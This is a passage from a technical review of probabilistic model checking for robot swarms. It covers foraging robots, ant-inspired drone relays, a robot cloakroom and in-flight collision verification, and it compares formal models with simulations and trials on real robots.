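A swarm of 500 would therefore end at 1.4 million or less, well below 1.9 million. Either the check covered a shorter period, or the program used different values from those in the paper.

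In the last query, robots no longer rest for a fixed time. At each step, a resting robot starts searching with probability

γs = (λD − H′) / N

where N is the size of the swarm, D is again the number that have just completed a deposit, and H′ is the number that have just come home with nothing. More robots go out when others are succeeding, and the parameter λ, which ranged from 0 to 1.5, controls how strongly they respond.

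Konur and colleagues explain the 0.99 figure by saying that at least 10 robots are searching at "almost all time points", which would make it a share of time rather than of settings. A share of settings that high would be surprising. The number of robots leaving the nest at any step is at most about λ times the number that have just delivered food. When λ is below 1, as it is for 100 of the 151 values tested, each wave of searchers should therefore be smaller than the last, until hardly any are left.

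### What the model leaves out

The model replaces chance with averages, which removes the differences between runs. If ten robots are searching and γf is 0.5, exactly five find food in the model. Ten independent robots would split evenly only about a quarter of the time. These differences tend to even out in a large swarm, but they matter when a designer wants to know how likely a streak of bad luck is to drain the swarm's energy.

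Rounding adds another error when few robots are in a state. If four robots are searching and γf is 0.1, the expected number of finds is 0.4, which rounds to zero. In the model, none of them would find food before their time ran out unless other robots joined them. Four robots searching independently would have a 34% chance of at least one find at each step.

The model also has no positions, so a robot next to the nest is as likely to find food as one at the far edge of the arena, and robots never get in each other's way. In *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots*, Lerman and Galstyan (2002) had modelled robots that only collect objects and found that, because of interference, a larger group collects more in total but less per robot. In the basic PRISM model, apart from rounding, doubling the number of robots doubles the energy the swarm gains or loses.

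Konur and colleagues restored some of this competition by making a successful grab less likely when more robots were searching. *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking* (Konur, Dixon and Fisher, 2012) extended the 2010 work. According to Dixon's later summary, it varied the chances of finding and grabbing food with the number of robots doing each task, and in one version replaced all the time limits with probabilities.

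### Foraging swarms of any size

The PRISM queries covered at most 500 robots. Lomuscio and Pirovano (2018), in *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, pointed out that results of this kind give no guarantee for larger swarms. They extended the emergence threshold of Kouvaros and Lomuscio to robots that act at random, for properties with a deadline. In one example, a swarm of 38 or more robots has a probability of at least 0.95 of visiting every square of a 3 × 3 grid within seven time steps.

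In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019) then removed the need for a deadline and applied a new method to foraging. Their abstract model records only whether at least one robot is in each state, as did the abstract agent that Kouvaros and Lomuscio used for the alpha algorithm. Any upper limit on the probability of an event in the abstract model, such as 0.5, also holds for every real swarm that the model covers.

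Their robot leaves the nest with probability 0.5 at each attempt and finds food with probability 0.3 at each step of searching. It gives up after three steps without success, and food can be up to three steps away. They asked how likely the swarm is to deposit two items within a given number of steps:

| Time steps | Probability of two deposits, for any number of robots |
|---|---|
| 6 | at most 0.50 |
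| 8 | at most 0.75 |
| 10 | at most 0.90 |
| 12 | at most 0.95 |
| 14 | at most 0.99 |

Even a thousand robots could not do better than this, because the robots take turns and each time step is a single action by one robot. Six steps therefore allow six actions by the whole swarm, however large it is, so the limits concern the amount of work done and not the time on a clock. They are upper limits on how well the swarm could do if the robots acted in the most favourable order, so they do not guarantee that it will bring back any food.

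Some of these limits are also very loose. To deliver one item, a robot must at least leave the nest, find food and deposit it, so two items need at least six actions. Delivering them in six steps requires every action to succeed at the first attempt. The probability of leaving the nest and finding food twice without a failure is (0.5 × 0.3)² = 0.0225, so the true probability for six steps is at most about 2%, while the limit is 50%. The gap arises because the abstract model does not record whether a robot depositing food was the only one carrying any. It therefore allows for others still waiting to make a deposit, even if no other robot has found food.

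In 2022 the same researchers published an extended version, *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, which allows different types of robot in one swarm. They combined robots that search up to two units away with robots that search only one. The probability that such a swarm deposits a single item is at most 0.25 within four steps and at most 0.9 within ten. The abstract model had 766,977 states and took a little over four minutes to build.

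The program returns true, false or "fail". If a limit holds in the abstract model, the program also checks the smallest swarms directly before returning an answer for all sizes. If the limit does not hold in the abstract model, the program returns "fail", because the violation may come from an impossible run, such as one with an endless supply of robots carrying food, and the question stays open. For example, the program could not confirm that the chance of two deposits within six steps is at most 25%, although the chance is about 2% in the calculation above. A more precise abstraction might settle that case, but the general problem is undecidable, so no program can answer every question of this kind.

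## Comparing the models with simulations and real robots

Only evidence from outside a formal model can show whether it resembles the robots. Dixon accepted this in 2015, when she presented verification as a way to design swarms more methodically and not as a substitute for simulations or trials with physical robots. For the alpha algorithm, her group's own evidence of this kind came from NetLogo simulations. Later work on other swarms allows closer comparisons, in one case with real robots on a laboratory floor and in another with drones outdoors.

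### A flying swarm that imitates ants

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming* (Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, 2016) models a swarm that sets up an emergency radio link. An operator launches small fixed-wing aircraft from a base to find a person on the ground and relay messages between the operator and that person. The aircraft do not know their positions and have only onboard motion sensors and short-range radio. Sabine Hauert and colleagues had designed and simulated this swarm in 2008, taking the idea from army ants, which lay chemical trails (pheromones) to food.

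The aircraft fly outwards over an imaginary grid that branches left and right every 100 metres. An aircraft that reaches an empty position stays there as a relay. Each relay stores a pheromone level, a number that falls over time and rises when other aircraft pass. If it runs out, the relay flies home, unless there is another relay beyond it. An aircraft that reaches an occupied position flies on, choosing the left branch with probability

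p = (0.75 + φL)² / [(0.75 + φL)² + (0.75 + φR)²]

where φL and φR are the pheromone levels at the next positions to the left and right, and an empty position counts as zero. If there is a new relay on the left with a level of 0.7 and nobody on the right, p is about 0.79. Most aircraft therefore follow the trail, but about a fifth explore. A correction then makes all positions at the same distance from the base equally likely when pheromone levels are equal. Without it, the middle position 200 metres out, which has two routes leading to it, would get half the traffic and the two outer positions a quarter each.

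To build a finite model, Gainer and colleagues made each step last 10 seconds, the time an aircraft takes to fly 100 metres, and rounded pheromone to a few whole-number levels. Where they could, they used a counting abstraction, which records how many aircraft are at each position. In the original simulations the operator launched an aircraft every 7.5 to 22.5 seconds, but this variation made the model too large, so they launched exactly one per step. They compared two models that differed only in launch timing and found very minor differences. They also ignored collisions, which involved 2.6% of 7,500 aircraft over 500 trials of the original simulations.

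Even after these simplifications, PRISM could check the model exhaustively only for five, six or seven aircraft. For swarms of up to 20, Gainer and colleagues used statistical model checking, in which the program generates random runs of the model and estimates a probability from the share that satisfy the property. This method can handle much larger models because it doesn't build the full set of states. But it doesn't cover every possible run, so its estimates have a sampling error, as a simulation's do. With 500 runs, the margin of error averaged two percentage points either way, at 99% confidence.

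Gainer and colleagues compared the two methods with the 2008 simulations on the probability that the swarm would reach a user 200 to 500 metres away within 30 minutes. The model's probabilities followed the simulated ones closely as the swarm grew from 5 to 20 aircraft, with larger gaps at sizes 5, 9, 10 and 16. The researchers expected some gaps because the model and the simulations were each run only 500 times. For five aircraft, the exhaustive result has no sampling error, so any gap between it and the simulations must come from the simulations' sampling or the model's simplifications.

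The close match is good evidence that the simplifications had little effect on the results. But the simulated aircraft followed the same rules and branching formula, so the comparison doesn't test whether real aircraft would behave this way.

The model also gave separate results for each location. With five aircraft, the probability of reaching a given position within 30 minutes was at least 0.89 at 200 metres, but between 0.04 and 0.32 at 500 metres. The probability drops because the rules make each aircraft stop at the first empty position, so one can reach a point 500 metres out only if the other four already form a relay path to it.

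Gainer and colleagues also calculated the expected time for the swarm to reach a user at each position if it keeps trying until it succeeds. They suggest using these times to plan a deployment, but the model sets no limit on flying time, so an operator would still have to compare the times, which are in hours, with battery life. A technical-report version of the paper describes such properties as "impossible to ascertain using simulation alone", while the published abstract says only that they complement simulation results. The published wording is fairer because the expected times for more than seven aircraft themselves came from sampling, with 4,000 runs.

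### When the methods disagree

By 2020 Dixon was recommending a combination of formal verification, simulation-based testing and experiments with real robots. She and her co-authors had already set out a procedure for this in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016). They regard model checking as offering the most coverage and experiments the most realism, with simulation in between, so they check the same requirement in all three ways. If the results differ, they look for the mistake in the models or in how they wrote down the requirement, correct it and check again.

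Dixon and her colleagues made this comparison with a single robot, BERT 2, which hands a table leg to a person. The robot should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand in the right place and is pulling gently. As Dixon reported in her talk, simulation showed that the gripper sometimes dropped the leg. Ten people then carried out ten handovers each with the real robot. These trials showed that the pressure and location sensors sometimes reported a mistake when the person had done everything correctly, a fault that the simulator did not include. The original PRISM model included neither fault, so checking it more exhaustively could not have found them.

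Agreement reached only after such corrections is weaker evidence than agreement at the first attempt, because the researchers have already adjusted the models to fit one another. New experiments would test the corrected models better.

In the same talk, Dixon said her group verifies a robot's high-level decisions and leaves out low-level control such as movement. She also said formal verification may not be the best technique for requirements about speed or closeness. This approach suits a robot assistant better than a swarm, because in the alpha algorithm the decision to turn back depends on distance, and the failing traces depend on how far a robot moves in one step compared with its wireless range.

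### A cloakroom run by robots

Researchers in Bristol, including Hauert, applied the corroborative procedure to a swarm that stores and fetches coats at public events. They first needed safety requirements for the whole swarm, because existing international robot standards cover individual machines. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a six-stage process for this, adapted from guidance on the safety of machine-learning components. The stages are defining the scope, writing safety requirements, planning the data, designing the behaviour, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, the developers collect evidence for a written argument that the swarm is safe.

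AERoS matches the method of checking to each requirement. One requirement limits the increase in hard collisions when half the swarm has faulty wheel motors. Abeywickrama and colleagues recommend simulation or physical tests for this, because a faulty wheel is difficult to model formally. They recommend a probabilistic model for another requirement, that fewer than 10% of the robots are stationary outside the delivery area at any time.

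In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues then tested a small version of the cloakroom. Five robots, each 25 centimetres across, searched a square arena 3.7 metres wide for three carriers and took them to a strip along one wall. The robots had to stay out of a zone of 85 by 185 centimetres in front of a fire exit, and only one at a time was allowed in a buffer around the zone. The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, 10 in a detailed one that included friction, collisions and sensor noise, and 5 with real robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds.

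The robots broke the fire-exit rule at every level. This is not surprising, because they moved at random and had no instruction to avoid the exit. The forbidden zone takes up about 11.5% of the floor. If five robots were scattered independently over the whole arena, at least one would be in the zone about 46% of the time, or roughly 91 seconds in every 200. The measured times are shorter, as one would expect of robots that start on the opposite side:

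| Average time in a 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the forbidden zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| One robot in the buffer | 31 s | 80 s |
| More than one robot in the buffer | 11 s | 44 s |

The simulator therefore correctly predicted that the robots would break the rule but underestimated how long they would break it for. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the difference to the robots' random movements and to small inaccuracies that build up over a trial. Ten simulated trials and five real ones are too few to show how much each contributed. Overhead cameras also lost track of a real robot when it went under a carrier, once for 22.8 seconds, and position data covered between 79% and 90% of the recorded time.

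The buffer figures are less reliable for comparison. The paper says that in the formal model, a robot in the forbidden zone also counts as being in the buffer. The total time with robots in the buffer should then be at least as long as the time with a robot in the forbidden zone, but the simulation gives 42 seconds for the buffer and 46 for the forbidden zone. The team must have used a different rule for at least some of these figures.

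### Can a model built from simulations find anything new?

For the formal part of the study, Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted the counting model of the foraging swarm. Each robot in their model searches, picks up a carrier and drops it off, with a separate collision-avoidance state for each activity, much as Dixon had suggested for the foraging robots. Like the foraging model, theirs does not include the robots' positions, so it cannot show whether a robot is near the fire exit.

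To check the fire-exit rule, the team filled a PRISM model with simulation data. They averaged the data over all trials, grouped the probabilities of the robots' states into five levels, and recorded at each time step whether robots were in the forbidden zone or the buffer. PRISM then checked about 55 properties. The property "no robot ever enters the forbidden zone" failed, and PRISM returned a trace in which a robot enters at step 11.

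This model could hardly reveal a danger that was absent from the simulations. It appears to have one state for each of 200 time steps. In the version built from the detailed simulation, a robot is in the forbidden zone in 46 of the states, which matches the 46 seconds measured directly in that simulation. In the version built from the simple simulation, the number is 14. PRISM checked every state, but the states summarized runs that the team had already observed. Averaging may even have hidden rare events. If all five robots had blocked the exit together in one trial out of 1,000, the average would barely have changed.

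A model built from data can sometimes produce runs that the data does not contain. If the researchers had estimated how likely a robot is to move from each part of the floor to the next, PRISM could have combined movements from different trials into new runs. The model of the ant-inspired swarm can also produce new runs, because its transitions come from the aircraft's rules. In the cloakroom study, the formal check and the simulations are not independent, so their agreement adds little confidence. The trials with real robots provide much stronger corroboration.

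The formal work was still useful in other ways. The queries showed that robots in the simple simulation spent more time avoiding collisions than doing their tasks, and the team plans to add random time limits to keep them from getting stuck. The verification engineers also noticed that the simulated robots had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, and the designers added one. Similarly, Dixon's group found a wrongly set flag in a domestic robot assistant by reading its rules, not by running the model checker.

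The team also found that the simple simulation broke the rule that fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still for more than ten seconds. In a swarm of five, one such robot is enough to break the rule, while a swarm of 100 could have nine.

### Checking for collisions in flight

Another way to narrow the gap between model and robot is to repeat the check while the robots are moving, starting from their measured positions. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) did this with eight drones outdoors in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*. Every half-second, each drone uses its estimated position and velocity, with an allowance for measurement error, to calculate a box that should contain every state it could reach in the next four seconds. It broadcasts the box by radio and compares it with the boxes it receives. If two boxes do not overlap and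 the assumptions behind them hold, those drones cannot collide during the period that both boxes cover. If a drone's box overlaps another, it brakes and hovers.

The boxes are deliberately too large, which is safe but can cause false alarms. The program reduces the excess by dividing the four seconds into shorter steps and recalculating for as long as it has time. A complete check takes about 500 to 520 milliseconds, most of which is radio delay.

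Phillips and colleagues made 140 outdoor vehicle flights, including six with all eight drones together. To test the system, they ordered the drones to fly to the same point at the same altitude. The drones detected all 140 impending collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before impact would have occurred, and avoided every one. Most work of this kind provides far less physical evidence. In the group's survey of 330 papers on robot swarms, only 8% reported outdoor experiments, and only 1% involved flying more than three drones outdoors.

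The check in flight covers only the next four seconds for these particular drones, unlike a proof made before deployment, and it cannot show that the swarm will stay connected or complete its task. But it needs no model of the mission or the swarm's rules, so it can catch a mistaken command that nobody foresaw. It also largely avoids state explosion, because each of the eight drones makes only seven comparisons. Phillips and colleagues calculate that the onboard computer could handle nearly 4,000 drones, although the radio network would fail with far fewer.

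The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the hardware. The program allows for a position error of 1.5 metres. If satellite positioning is off by more than that, a drone may be outside its own box, and two drones could collide even if their boxes never overlap. The program also uses a simple model to predict movement from current velocity, so a sudden change of course may not show up until the next check.

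Lost messages are a more serious problem, because a drone that receives no box from a neighbour detects no danger from it. About 40% of messages never arrived. Phillips and colleagues calculate that if a drone sends five messages before a possible collision, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. This calculation assumes that losses are independent. If interference blocks the radio for two seconds, several messages in a row will be lost, and the true chance will be lower.

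The calculation also requires enough time for five messages. Phillips and colleagues give the longest acceptable interval between messages as (T + τ)/4, where T is the four-second horizon and τ is the radio delay. The plus sign appears to be a mistake, because by their own definitions a delay uses up part of the four seconds. The formula should be (T − τ)/4. With a typical delay of half a second, the limit is about 0.9 seconds, so the chosen interval of 0.5 seconds is short enough. But the longest delay they recorded was almost 2.8 seconds. If every message took that long, only three could arrive before the collision, and the chance of receiving at least one would fall to about 94%.

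The true failure rate remains uncertain after 140 successes, because a system that missed 2% of collisions would still have about a 6% chance of catching 140 in a row.

Schupp and colleagues used a related calculation before deployment, on the robots that synchronise their flashing lights. They modelled each robot as a hybrid automaton, which combines separate modes with quantities that change continuously, such as a clock, and calculated sets of values that the clocks could reach. When each clock started at an exact value, they could show that as many as 280 robots would end up flashing in unison, but this covered only one starting position for the swarm. When they let each clock start anywhere in a range one hundredth as wide as the flashing threshold, the program could still show that two robots would synchronise. With three robots, the range led to too many different sequences of flashes,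 and the program ran out of time after a minute. The drones' program also starts from a range of values, but it calculates only four seconds ahead and starts again from new measurements every half-second.
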